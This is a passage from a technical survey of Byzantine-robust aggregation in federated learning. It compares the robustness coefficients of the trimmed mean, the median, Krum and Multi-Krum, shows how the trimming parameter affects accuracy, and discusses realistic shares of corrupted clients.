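| Norm limit | 1.2 | 207 | 419 |
| Accuracy on committee data | 13.1 | 262 | 2,085 |
| Ranking and selection | 2.6 | 2.6 | 23.5 |

Ranking takes the same time for both models because the nodes sort scores, not parameters. The other two steps take almost all the time for the larger model. With b = 1, the rule would require the nodes to cut half a score at each end, which is impossible, so such a small test is weak evidence about the trimming.

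When the number of clients doubled to 20, the committee grew from three members to five, and the accuracy check for ResNet-18 took 1.64 times as long on the fast link. This is close to 5/3, the ratio of the committee sizes, which suggests that the times are for checking one update, not a whole round. A committee of 21 would then take about half an hour per update. On the same laptop, checking 100 updates one after another would take about 51 hours, and 500 rounds would take nearly three years. More machines would shorten this, since the checks are independent. But if the corrupted share stays the same, b grows with n, so the number of checks, n(2b + 1), grows with the square of n.

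The timings also apply only when the nodes follow the protocol and at most try to learn more than they should. Protecting against nodes that falsify the calculation takes longer.

One version of the score takes half the time by using the model's average confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class. This version needs neither labels nor a test of the current model. Under the strongest attack, it was as accurate as the original, with 73.5% on CIFAR-10. However, a model can be confidently wrong, and the attackers in these tests did not try to exploit this because they chose their updates by accuracy.

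## Comparing the rules in the worst case

The guarantees described so far are hard to compare because Yin and colleagues bound the distance between the trimmed mean and the correct value, while Blanchard and colleagues bound the angle between Krum's choice and the true gradient. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced the robustness coefficient κ, which gives a single scale for comparing all rules that use only the updates.

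### The robustness coefficient

Suppose that the operator has set b = f. Take any n updates and call some n − f of them honest. Let m be the average of these honest updates and V their variance, meaning their average squared distance from m. If the rule returns R, its squared error relative to the spread of the honest updates is ‖R − m‖² / V. The robustness coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take, or approach:

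κ = max ‖R − m‖² / V, over all possible updates and all choices of the n − f honest ones.

In the ten-client example, the honest values have mean 1.0 and variance V = 0.015. The trimmed mean returns 1.05, so the ratio of its squared error to V is 0.0025/0.015 = 0.17. Multi-Krum with k = 8 returns 1.0, so its ratio is 0. These ratios are for one set of updates, while κ is the worst ratio over all possible sets. The plain mean has an infinite κ because one corrupted client can move it any distance without changing V.

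Dividing by V makes κ independent of the units and size of the gradients. It also means that if all the honest updates are identical, a rule with a finite κ must return exactly that update.

The maximum is taken over every choice of honest clients because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the server does not know which clients are corrupted. With ten clients and f = 2, there are 45 possible corrupted pairs. The rule produces one output from the ten updates, and κ measures that output against the pair that gives the worst result.

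*Fixing by Mixing* calls a rule robust "with coefficient κ" for any κ that is large enough, so κ can be a loose bound. Bareilles and colleagues define κ as the smallest such number, which is the definition used above. Under this definition, every published coefficient is an upper bound on κ, and any worked example gives a lower bound.

### The floor

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose eight of ten clients send 0, two send 1, and f = 2. If the two 1s are corrupted, all the honest updates are 0, so the rule must return 0. But two of the clients sending 0 could be corrupted instead. The honest updates are then six 0s and two 1s, which have mean 0.25 and variance 0.1875. The rule still returns 0, so the ratio of its squared error to the variance is 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f).

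In general, n − f clients send 0 and f send 1. In the second case, the honest mean is f/(n − f) and the variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², so the ratio is f/(n − 2f). If f is at least n/2, the honest updates in the second case can all be 1, and the rule would have to return both 0 and 1 for the same input. The same argument therefore shows that f must be less than n/2.

Like the limit of one half, the floor does not bind a server with good validation data.

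### The published bounds

The table gives the known bounds on κ for b = f and an even number of clients. The bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum apply to the version that counts n − b − 1 neighbours.

| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most | n = 20, f = 4 | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | f/(n − 2f) | no limit | 0.33 or more | 0.13 or more |
| Trimmed mean | f/(n − 2f) | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.33 to 2.67 | 0.13 to 0.84 |
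| Median of each parameter | (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 1.29 to 7.11 | 1.20 to 5.06 |
| Krum | (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 1.29 to 7.77 | 1.20 to 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, k = n − f | 4f/(n − 2f) | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f) | 1.33 to 4.43 | 0.50 to 2.62 |

The upper bounds for the trimmed mean and the median come from *Fixing by Mixing*, and those for Krum and Multi-Krum from Bareilles and colleagues. The older bound for Krum was 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), or 8 for 20 clients, so the improvement is small.

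The lower bound for Krum comes from an example with ten clients, two of them corrupted (f = 2). Four honest clients send 1, and the other four honest clients and both corrupted clients send 0. Krum returns 0 because the six clients that send 0 have closer neighbours. The honest updates have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, so the squared error is 0.25 and its ratio to the variance is 1. The median also returns 0, so the same lower bound applies to it.

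Upper bounds alone cannot rank the rules, because a high upper bound may only reflect a weak proof. For n = 20 and f = 4, the four ranges in the table overlap. For n = 100 and f = 10, the trimmed mean's upper bound of 0.84 is below the lower bound of 1.20 for Krum and the median, so the trimmed mean is better than both in the worst case. The ranges of Krum and the median still overlap, and Multi-Krum's range overlaps all the others.

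### The trimmed mean reaches the floor

Bareilles and colleagues list the exact κ of the trimmed mean as an open problem, but a short argument is enough to find it. For a single parameter, raising an input never lowers the trimmed mean, so the corrupted clients maximize the result by sending values above every honest one. The server then deletes the f corrupted values and the f lowest honest values, and averages the n − 2f highest honest values.

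Suppose this average lies a distance δ above the honest mean. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the f deleted honest values lie, on average, (n − 2f)δ/f below it. With ten clients and f = 2, six values lie δ above the mean on average and two lie 3δ below it. The variance is smallest when the values within each group are equal, which makes it (6δ² + 2·9δ²)/8 = 3δ². The ratio δ²/V is therefore at most 1/3. For general n and f, the same calculation gives a limit of f/(n − 2f), which also applies when the result is pushed downwards. Both the squared error and the variance are sums over parameters, so the limit also holds for whole updates.

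The trimmed mean's κ is therefore exactly f/(n − 2f), the lowest possible value, and the published bound of 2.67 for 20 clients is eight times the exact value. The proof is loose because it covers the case where the server keeps f corrupted values and deletes 2f honest ones, and adds up their deviations as if they were all in the same direction. In that case, the deleted honest values come from both ends, so their deviations partly cancel.

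By a similar argument, the median's κ is 1.29 for n = 20 and f = 4. When four corrupted clients send very high values, the median is the average of the tenth and eleventh lowest honest values, which is no higher than the average of the top seven honest values. That average can exceed the honest mean by at most √(9/7) standard deviations.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, propose a rule that shortens outlying updates instead of deleting them. They prove that its κ is at most 2f/(n − 3f), which is 1.0 for n = 20 and f = 4. They believe this is the lowest bound known for any rule, but the trimmed mean's 0.33 is lower. Their table also mistakenly repeats a factor of 6 in the older bound for the trimmed mean, which would give 6.0 here instead of 2.67.

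### Multi-Krum's bound

In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues published the first bound on κ for Multi-Krum. Earlier proofs that the rule is robust used other criteria. The argument has two steps:

1. Multi-Krum keeps the k updates with the smallest average squared distance to their neighbours. The average of these k distances is at most the average over the honest updates, which is at most 2V.
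2. Any update has at least n − 2f honest clients among its n − f nearest neighbours, counting itself. An update that is close to its neighbours is therefore close to some honest updates, and so cannot be far from the honest mean.

Even if every kept update were as bad as the worst one these steps allow, κ would be at most 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) for any k, including Krum's k = 1. But at most f of the kept updates are corrupted, so their share of the average is at most f/k. This gives a second bound that improves as k grows, and the theorem takes the smaller of the two. The theorem prints "≥" where it means "≤". For n = 20 and f = 4, the smaller bound is 7.8 for k up to 9, then 7.6 at k = 10, 6.2 at k = 12, 5.2 at k = 14 and 4.4 at k = 16. For n = 100 and f = 10, it starts to fall at k = 39.

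This bound is also loose. If no client is corrupted and k = n, Multi-Krum is the plain mean and makes no error, yet the formula gives 1. The proof ignores that honest updates' deviations from their own mean cancel when nearly all of them are kept. Applying the argument used for the trimmed mean to the honest updates that Multi-Krum keeps lowers its upper bound from 4.43 to 2.37 for n = 20 and f = 4, and from 2.62 to 0.87 for n = 100 and f = 10. Krum's lower bound in the second setting is 1.20, so Multi-Krum with k = 90 is better than Krum in the worst case there, which the published bounds support but do not prove.

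### A hard case for Multi-Krum

The lower bound of 4f/(n − 2f) comes from the earlier example in which two of ten clients send −1, six send 0, and two send a value just under +1. Multi-Krum with k = 8 drops the −1s and returns about 0.25, while the trimmed mean returns 0.

How bad these answers are depends on which pair is corrupted:

| Corrupted pair | Honest mean | Honest variance | Ratio, Multi-Krum | Ratio, trimmed mean |
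|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both near +1 | −0.25 | 0.1875 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Both at −1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.33 |
| One at each end | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two of the 0s | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

Multi-Krum has zero error if the −1s are corrupted. If the values near +1 are corrupted, it has dropped the honest pair and kept the corrupted one, and its error is 0.5. That is twice the trimmed mean's error, so Multi-Krum's ratio is four times as high. The trimmed mean does not require identifying which outer pair is corrupted, and its ratio never exceeds the floor.

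The same construction works whenever n > 3f, so in the worst case the squared error of Multi-Krum with k = n − f is at least four times that of the trimmed mean. The attackers have to know roughly where the unusual honest updates lie, but they don't need to send anything more extreme than those updates.

Although k = 6 helps in this example, it does worse than k = 8 in the example with two camps. The six 0s rank first there, and the ratio is 1 for k = 6, compared with 0.25 for k = 8. The upper bound is best at k = n − f, but the best k in the worst case is unknown.

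### Likely corruption

The worst case may be rare, and a rule with a lower κ can do worse on the updates a server receives in practice. In the earlier example, where each of four pairs of honest clients changed a different parameter, the honest mean was 0.25 for each parameter and the variance was 0.75. The trimmed mean returned zero, so its squared error was 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 and its ratio of squared error to variance was 1/3. Multi-Krum with k = 8 has a ratio of at most 0.08 in that example.

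The example also shows that a rule with the lowest possible κ can fail to make progress. The trimmed mean meets its guarantee of κ = 1/3 here but leaves the model unchanged. The bound on its squared error is κ times the variance of the honest updates, and this variance is three times the squared length of their mean, so an update of zero satisfies the bound.

The plain mean has an infinite κ, yet Peng and colleagues found that it can have a smaller error than robust rules when corrupted clients can only change labels. κ measures the worst case, so it also covers updates that these clients would not send.

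### The number of parameters

The formulas for κ do not contain d, but V grows with d. If honest clients vary independently with variance σ² in each parameter, a rule with κ = 1/3 can have a squared error of dσ²/3.

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) uses a stricter coefficient, which replaces V with the variance of the honest updates in the direction where they vary most. The paper's rule examines every set of n − f updates and averages the one whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Its coefficient is at most 4f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))², or 1.78 for n = 20 and f = 4. The rule must examine 4,845 sets in that case, but about 17 trillion for n = 100 and f = 10.

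Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, avoid the search with a form of iterative filtering. The server gives every update a weight of 1, finds the direction in which the weighted updates vary most, and reduces the weights of those farthest out in that direction. It repeats this until the total weight falls below n − 2f, then returns the weighted mean from the step where the largest variance was smallest. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the filter's stricter coefficient is of order f/(n − 2f), which is within a constant factor of the floor.

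The searching rule's advantage depends on the number of clients as well as on d. With 20 clients and f = 4, the 16 honest updates can differ from their mean in at most 15 independent directions, so at least one direction has variance V/15 or more. The rule's guarantee on the squared error is then at best 1.78V/15 = 0.12V, about a third of the trimmed mean's 0.33V. If all the variation lies in one direction, the guarantee is 1.78V, worse than the trimmed mean's. With thousands of clients, the advantage can be a factor in the thousands.

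The worst-case bounds also depend on whether the criterion squares the distances. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) uses a linear criterion, which does not square them. Its bound for the median of each parameter is 2√d(1 + f/(n − 2f)), whereas the bound under the squared criterion does not depend on d, the number of parameters. With n = 20 clients, f = 4 of them corrupted, and a million parameters, the linear bound is about 2,700. For the same n and f, the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, has a linear bound of 2.67 for any number of parameters.

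### Many rounds

κ describes a single round, and small errors can add up if they always point the same way. Suppose that 16 honest clients' values for a parameter are normally distributed around the correct value with standard deviation σ, and that four corrupted clients always send very high values. The trimmed mean is then about 0.4σ too high in every round. That is a ratio of about 0.17, half the worst case. The random error of the honest average is about 0.25σ per round, but it changes sign. Over 100 rounds it adds up to only about 2.5σ, compared with about 40σ for the attackers' push.

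A server that treats each round separately cannot detect that the same four clients are always on the high side. Gaucher and colleagues note that when clients send noisy gradients, the server must know which client sent which update to reach the lowest possible error. It can then average each client's updates over several rounds, which reduces the honest clients' noise but not a constant shift by the corrupted clients. κ does not account for this averaging because it measures a rule on one set of updates at a time, but it does enter the bounds on the final training error, where it multiplies the heterogeneity G².

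κ also assumes that the number of corrupted clients is the same in every round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* applies the usual condition for Krum, n ≥ 2f + 3, to the clients present in each round. Ten active clients can include three corrupted ones, but if only eight take part, the limit is two. In a round where f exceeds b, the values in the table no longer apply, and even where b exceeds f the floor rises to b/(n − f − b).

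## Choosing the fraction to discard

The robustness coefficients in the last section are for the case where b equals f. An operator seldom knows f, so b is usually too small or too large, and both mistakes reduce accuracy.

### What b controls

The trimming fraction β = b/n applies to each end, so a 10% trim discards 20% of the values. Top-k selection with k = n − b discards 10% of the updates for the same b. The table gives the results for the ten-client example, where f is 2 and the honest mean is 1.0.

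| b | Values the trimmed mean averages | Trimmed mean | Updates Multi-Krum keeps | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20.8 | 10 | 20.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 13.4 | 9 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.05 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.05 | 7 | 0.97 or 1.03 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.05 | needs 11 clients | |

With b = 1, the trimmed mean deletes 0.8 and one of the 100s. The other eight values add up to 107.2, so their mean is 13.4. With b = 2, it deletes both 100s and the result falls to about 1.0. Raising b further changes almost nothing, but only because the honest values in this example lie close together and almost symmetrically around 1.0.

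### When b is too small

If all f corrupted clients send the same value, larger than any honest one, the trimmed mean deletes b copies of it, and the other f − b make up a share (f − b)/(n − 2b) of the average. In the example this share is 1/8, and the corrupted clients can make the error as large as they like by raising the value. If every honest client sends 0 and every corrupted one sends 1, the honest updates have no variance but the trimmed mean is above zero, so no finite κ can bound the error. Chen and colleagues use this case to prove that a rule built for b corrupted clients may offer no protection against b + 1.

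They also prove that training can diverge. Their model has a single parameter w, and every client's loss is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. The honest clients train normally. In round t, each corrupted client returns n times the absolute value of the honest clients' result, plus t. The corrupted values that survive trimming outweigh the honest ones, so the new parameter is at least t(f − b)/(n − 2b). With ten clients, f = 2 and b = 1, it is at least 12.5 after round 100 and 125 after round 1,000. This happens from any starting point and with any constant step size.

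The theorem shows that such a rule exists, with the trimmed mean as the example, but it does not cover every rule. The coordinate-wise median, for example, has no b that an operator could set too low. The proof also relies on corrupted clients sending ever larger values, so a server that also limits the length of each update would at least slow the divergence.

### When b is too large

Any rule that withstands b corrupted clients has a worst-case error of at least b/(n − f − b) when only f are corrupted. This error, like κ, is the squared error divided by the variance of the honest updates. Chen and colleagues prove the bound by extending the argument for b = f. Let n − b clients send 0 and b clients send 1. The clients that send 1 might be the corrupted ones, so the rule must return 0. If the corrupted clients are instead f of those sending 0, the honest updates have mean b/(n − f) and variance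 b(n − f − b)/(n − f)², so returning 0 gives an error of b/(n − f − b).

With n = 16, b = 7 and f = 4, suppose nine clients send 0 and seven send 1. The 12 honest clients are the seven that send 1 and five that send 0. The trimmed mean is 0, even though more than half of the honest clients sent 1. The honest mean is 0.58 and the honest variance is 0.243, so the squared error of 0.340 is 1.4 times the variance. With b = 4, the same construction gives a ratio of 0.5. Raising b from 4 to 7 therefore increases the possible error from 0.71 to 1.18 honest standard deviations.

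Chen and colleagues show that a version of Krum, which first replaces each update by an average of its nearest neighbours, comes within a factor of 84 of this floor. They give no figure for the trimmed mean when b is larger than f, but the argument used to find its exact κ for b = f also works here. The corrupted clients do the most damage by sending values above every honest one. The server then deletes the f corrupted values, the b − f highest honest values and the b lowest honest values. If the survivors' average lies δ above the honest mean, the honest variance is smallest when the survivors and the deleted high honest values are all equal. Then n − f − b honest values lie δ above the mean, b values lie (n − f − b)δ/b below it, and the variance is δ²(n − f − b)/b. The largest possible ratio of δ² to the variance is therefore b/(n − f − b), which equals the floor, so no rule has a better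 worst case than the trimmed mean for any f up to b.

Most systems probably have no corrupted clients most of the time, so f = 0 is the most common case. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) analysed this case before Chen and colleagues did. The floor on the error is then b/(n − b). For 16 clients it is 0.07 with b = 1, 0.33 with b = 4 and 0.78 with b = 7, whereas the plain mean has no error. Yang and colleagues also show that, over a whole training run with gradient descent, the best guaranteed outcome gets worse as the tolerated number of corrupted clients grows.

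### Sixteen clients on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested both mistakes by training an image classifier with the trimmed mean for every b from 0 to 7. They divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images equally among 16 clients and drew a random class mix for each, with a = 0.1, 1 or 10. At a = 0.1, two random images from the same client share a class 55% of the time, compared with 10% for i.i.d. data. Either zero or four clients were corrupted, and corrupted clients sent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero.

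The model was ResNet-20, a small image network. Each client made one pass over its data per round for 800 rounds at a = 0.1, and two passes per round for 400 rounds at the other settings, so the total number of local steps was the same. The step size fell tenfold halfway through training and tenfold again after three quarters. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, where random guessing would score 10%.

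| b | a = 0.1, f = 0 | a = 0.1, f = 4 | a = 1, f = 0 | a = 1, f = 4 | a = 10, f = 0 | a = 10, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 10.01 | 78.76 | 10.11 | 80.24 | 10.01 |
| 1 | 62.28 | 12.85 | 77.31 | 10.04 | 79.45 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 53.01 | 9.17 | 77.13 | 10.00 | 79.63 | 9.85 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 11.46 | 76.76 | 23.98 | 78.28 | 25.70 |
| 4 | 48.47 | 54.58 | 76.80 | 74.19 | 77.93 | 75.80 |
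| 5 | 47.25 | 49.83 | 76.93 | 73.53 | 77.67 | 75.77 |
| 6 | 45.27 | 47.65 | 75.32 | 72.62 | 77.91 | 74.35 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 43.69 | 75.01 | 72.45 | 77.87 | 74.02 |

With four corrupted clients and a = 1, raising b from 3 to 4 increases accuracy from 23.98% to 74.19%. Each corrupted value is as likely to be positive as negative, and the noise is probably far larger than any honest value. With b = 3, a corrupted value survives only where all four have the same sign. This happens for just one parameter in eight, but the model still learns very little. If the corrupted clients had coordinated their signs, one of their values would have survived for every parameter.

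Setting b too high reduces accuracy only slightly when clients hold similar data. At a = 10, b = 7 lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, with or without corrupted clients. At a = 0.1 with no corrupted clients, accuracy falls from 65.61% with b = 0 to 43.38% with b = 7, because honest clients' values differ more and the server discards more of what distinguishes them.

At a = 0.1 and b = 4, accuracy in the table is higher with four corrupted clients (54.58%) than with none (48.47%), contrary to the worst-case formula, whose floor is 0.5 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. This is probably because the server deletes eight values per parameter in both cases. When four of the deleted values are noise, it averages eight of 12 honest values, and otherwise it averages eight of 16. The server would not delete an attacker's values as reliably if they were less conspicuous.

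The grid can also be used to estimate roughly how likely an attack must be for protection to be worthwhile. Suppose an operator expects either zero or four corrupted clients and cares only about average accuracy. At a = 1, choosing b = 4 over b = 0 lowers accuracy by 1.96 points if no clients are corrupted and raises it by 64.08 points if four are, so b = 4 gives higher average accuracy when the chance of an attack exceeds 3%. At a = 0.1, the loss is 17.14 points and the gain is 44.57, so the chance must exceed 28%. The safety margin should therefore depend on how much the clients' data differ.

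These results come from one rule and one simple attack. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* reports a smaller test with 20 simulated banks and a trimming fraction β of 0.30, in which the trimmed mean failed near a corrupted share of 30%. The paper recommends setting β above the largest corrupted share the operator expects. The data were synthetic, so the test adds little beyond the arithmetic.

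### Random samples of clients

A server with many clients usually draws a random sample in each round, and b must then cover the number of corrupted clients in the sample, which varies. Suppose that 10 of 100 clients are corrupted and 20 take part in each round. The sample contains two corrupted clients on average, so a 10% trim, b = 2, looks right. The probability of exactly j corrupted clients is

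P(j) = C(10, j) · C(90, 20 − j) / C(100, 20),

the same kind of formula as for SLVR's committees. It gives 9.5% for none, 26.8% for one and 31.8% for two. The remaining 32% of rounds have three or more, and the 10% trim fails in all of them. *FedLNS* (2026) uses the same model for random client participation and points out that the average corrupted share in a sample equals the share among all clients. The average is the wrong quantity for choosing b, because half the job is to survive the unlucky rounds.

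| b | Values averaged per parameter | Rounds with more than b corrupted clients | Expected number in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 31.9% | 159 |
| 3 | 14 | 11.0% | 55 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.5% | 13 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.39% | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.039% | 0.2 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.0024% | 0.01 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.00008% | 0.0004 |

An operator who wants 99% certainty that none of 500 rounds exceeds the bound needs b = 8, since b = 7 gives only 98.8%. The server then discards 16 of 20 values for each parameter to guard against a corrupted share of one tenth. In a typical round with two corrupted clients, the floor b/(n − f − b) is 0.8 with b = 8 and 0.125 with b = 2.

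Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give general conditions for the sample size. Write s for the number of clients drawn per round, q for the largest corrupted share among all clients, T for the number of rounds and p for the required certainty. Let x = b/s be the share of the sample that the rule withstands. The condition is that x lies between q and 1/2, and that

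s ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D, where D = x·ln(x/q) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − q)).

D measures how far the tolerated share x lies from the true share q. The probability that one sample contains more than b corrupted clients is at most e^(−sD), so the probability of this in any of T rounds is at most T·e^(−sD). Requiring this bound to be at most 1 − p and solving for s gives the condition. A server that uses all its clients in every round does not need the condition. If a server draws only one client per round and q = 0.1, its chance of avoiding every corrupted client drops below 1% after 44 rounds.

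If s is too small, no b below s/2 satisfies the condition. Allouah and colleagues prove that a sample of about ln(4T/(1 − p))/D + 2 clients is always enough, with D calculated for x = 1/2. For q = 0.1 and 99% certainty, this gives 26 clients for 500 rounds and 29 for 1,500. The total number of clients does not appear in the formula, so these samples are enough however many clients there are. They also prove that samples smaller than the formula gives by more than a constant factor fail with a probability above 1 − p.

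The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The sample of 20 in the table is below 26, yet exact calculation shows that b = 8 is safe there. In one of the paper's experiments, 15 of 150 clients were corrupted, the server drew 26 per round, and b was 11, although the condition strictly requires 12. The exact formula shows that b = 9 would have given 99% certainty and let the trimmed mean average eight values per parameter instead of four. In another experiment, with 30 of 150 clients corrupted and b set to half the sample, training on handwritten characters failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients, while the formula requires 57.

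Larger samples help because the corrupted share varies less from sample to sample, so b/s can be closer to q. Allouah and colleagues give a second threshold for the sample size, max{1/(1/2 − q)², 3/q} · ln(4T/(1 − p)) + 2. Beyond it, b/s is within a constant factor of q, and larger samples no longer improve the order of magnitude of the error due to corrupted clients. For q = 0.2 and 500 rounds, the threshold is 186 clients. At that size the condition still requires b = 65, or 35% of the sample.

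### How many clients are corrupted in practice

All of these formulas need a value for the corrupted share, and many papers choose it by convention. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) assumes that fewer than half the clients are corrupted and calls this a standard assumption. Half is the share at which protection becomes impossible, not an estimate of what an operator will encounter. Other papers deliberately test extreme shares. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) includes tests with 40% corrupted clients but describes such a share as unlikely in real systems.

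*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed estimate of the share of clients an attacker could realistically corrupt. For systems with thousands to billions of devices, that share is estimated at no more than 0.1% if the attacker only poisons data and 0.01% if the attacker crafts the updates. Earlier studies of attacks meant to lower overall accuracy had assumed 20% to 50%. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so a 25% share would mean one attacker controlled 250 million phones.

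Crafting updates requires breaking into the devices. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a large network of infected phones, or build one through a popular app. The attacker would also have to evade antivirus software and update the malicious code for each new version of the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone able to do this could earn more from bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no combining rule helps.

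At these low shares they consider plain averaging highly robust, and in 2021 it was the only rule in use in real applications. But in their own tests, when 0.01% of clients sent crafted updates, the accuracy of plain averaging fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. Poisoned data from 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by at most two points. With robust rules, even 1% corrupted clients lowered it by less than one point in most tests. However, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were given the actual number of corrupted clients in each round as b, which no real server would know, so these results don't show how much accuracy a wrong guess would lose.

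The estimate also assumes that the operator keeps out fake clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake client at $1 and a compromised real one at $100. In a system with 3,400 genuine clients, compromising 170 of them, or 5%, costs $17,000, while adding 179 fake ones to reach the same share costs $179. At equal numbers, fake clients lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 for compromised ones. But an attacker could make 30% of all clients fake for $1,458, and this lowered accuracy by 17 points even though the server limited the length of updates. The right b depends heavily on how hard it is to register a new client.

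The setting depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. The table shows the smallest b that gives a 99% chance of staying within the bound for all 500 rounds, when the server draws 50 clients per round from a very large pool.

| Corrupted share of all clients | Average number in a sample | b needed | Values averaged per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 1 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 2 | 46 |
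| 1% | 0.5 | 5 | 40 |
| 10% | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 20% | 10 | 23 | 4 |

At 30%, a sample of 50 is too small for any b, and the formula of Allouah and colleagues asks for 143.

Shejwalkar and colleagues count up to 100 members in systems run by groups of hospitals or banks. They consider crafted updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. A share of 0.1% is then less than one client, so the practical choice is between b = 0 and b = 1. In Chen and colleagues' grid, b = 1 lost between 0.8 and 3.3 points when no client was corrupted. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for protection against a single broken data pipeline, which is a more likely problem in a hospital than an attack.

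### Rules that need no estimate

Several rules don't need b or accept a rough value for it, but the lower bound on error still applies to them. With or without a b setting, a rule that withstands seven corrupted clients out of 16 must return 0 when nine clients send 0 and seven send 1. If all the clients are honest, it then makes the same error as before. FedGreed avoids this because it chooses k with validation data. Rules that use only the updates can at best keep the honest updates that trimming would discard, when the corrupted ones clearly stand apart.

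*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2024) limits the pull of each update instead of deleting any. The server picks the point where the pulls of all the updates balance. An update within a distance τ of that point pulls in proportion to its distance, and a farther one pulls with the fixed force τ. In the ten-client example with τ = 0.4, the two 100s together pull with force 0.8, and the eight honest values balance them at 1.1. If a third client sends 100 in place of an honest 1.0, the result moves only to 1.17, whereas the trimmed mean with b = 2 would return 17.55.

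For i.i.d. clients, the threshold τ should be of order √(d/N), where N is the number of examples per client, times a logarithm and a constant for the noise in the gradients. It does not depend on the corrupted share, so the operator has to know the spread of honest updates instead of the number of corrupted ones. The spread is easier to find out because honest clients can measure it on their own data, though corrupted clients may misreport it. Zhao and colleagues prove an error bound whose dependence on the corrupted share is nearly optimal when that share is small. Near one half, the bound grows with 1/√(1 − 2f/n), which is 2.2 at 40% corruption, compared with 5 for the factor 1/(1 − 2β) in the trimmed mean's bound. Clients with more examples get a smaller threshold because their gradients should be more accurate. The theory also covers clients whose data differ moderately, but not those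 with completely different data.

The fixed pull is also a weakness, because a corrupted update keeps shifting the estimate however distant it is. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting bias grows with the corrupted share and with the differences between honest clients. In one example with 19 clients, nine of them corrupted, the estimate drifted away even when it started at the exact honest mean. The paper proposes a rule that ignores every update farther than τ from the server's current estimate. The server averages the deviations of the remaining updates, moves the estimate by that average and repeats. In the ten-client example, this returns 1.0 whether two or three of the updates are 100, provided that the server starts near the honest values.

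This rule uses an assumed corrupted share q, setting τ² to (1 − q)/q times the sum of the honest variance and the squared distance between the estimate and the honest mean. Wang and colleagues find that it stays robust if the operator always assumes that about half the clients are corrupted. The factor (1 − q)/q is 9 for q = 0.1 and 1 for q = 0.5, so assuming one half gives a smaller radius. With q = 0.5, once the estimate reaches the honest mean, the server ignores every honest update farther away than the root-mean-square distance. Assuming one half is safe for the same reason as a large b, and it has the same kind of drawback. The server must also estimate the honest variance, which it cannot observe directly.

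Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, estimate the corrupted share anew in every round. The server gives each client a probability of being honest and repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. It computes the mean and the spread of the updates, weighting each one by its client's probability.
2. It recomputes the probabilities, which are lower for updates far from the mean relative to the spread.

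The estimated corrupted share is one minus the average probability. The method assumes that fewer than half the clients are corrupted and that honest updates are normally distributed around a common centre. Karakulev and colleagues tested it with 20 clients on three image datasets. Four or eight clients were corrupted in some tests, and in others the number varied by round, up to nine. They report that it matched the best competing rules across the attacks they tried, including reversed updates and flipped labels. Their less even data had a = 0.5, which is less uneven than the setting in Chen and colleagues' grid where setting b too high did the most harm.

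The method's test results are stronger than its theoretical support. The published bound, κ ≤ 4(1 + f/(n − 2f)), applies to an exact search for the n − f updates that lie closest together, with f known. The algorithm replaces that search with the probabilities, so the bound does not apply to it. The printed pseudocode also starts every probability at exactly 1, which the update formula cannot change, so an implementation returns the plain mean unless it starts them lower. Making a new estimate each round suits random sampling, where f changes with every draw. However, like any method that uses only the updates, this one fails in a round where most of the sample is corrupted.

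## Honest clients with unusual data

Trimming and selection discard updates that differ from the rest, and an honest client with unusual data sends such updates round after round. Chen and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that setting b too high reduces accuracy far more when the clients' data differ.

### Two clients against eight

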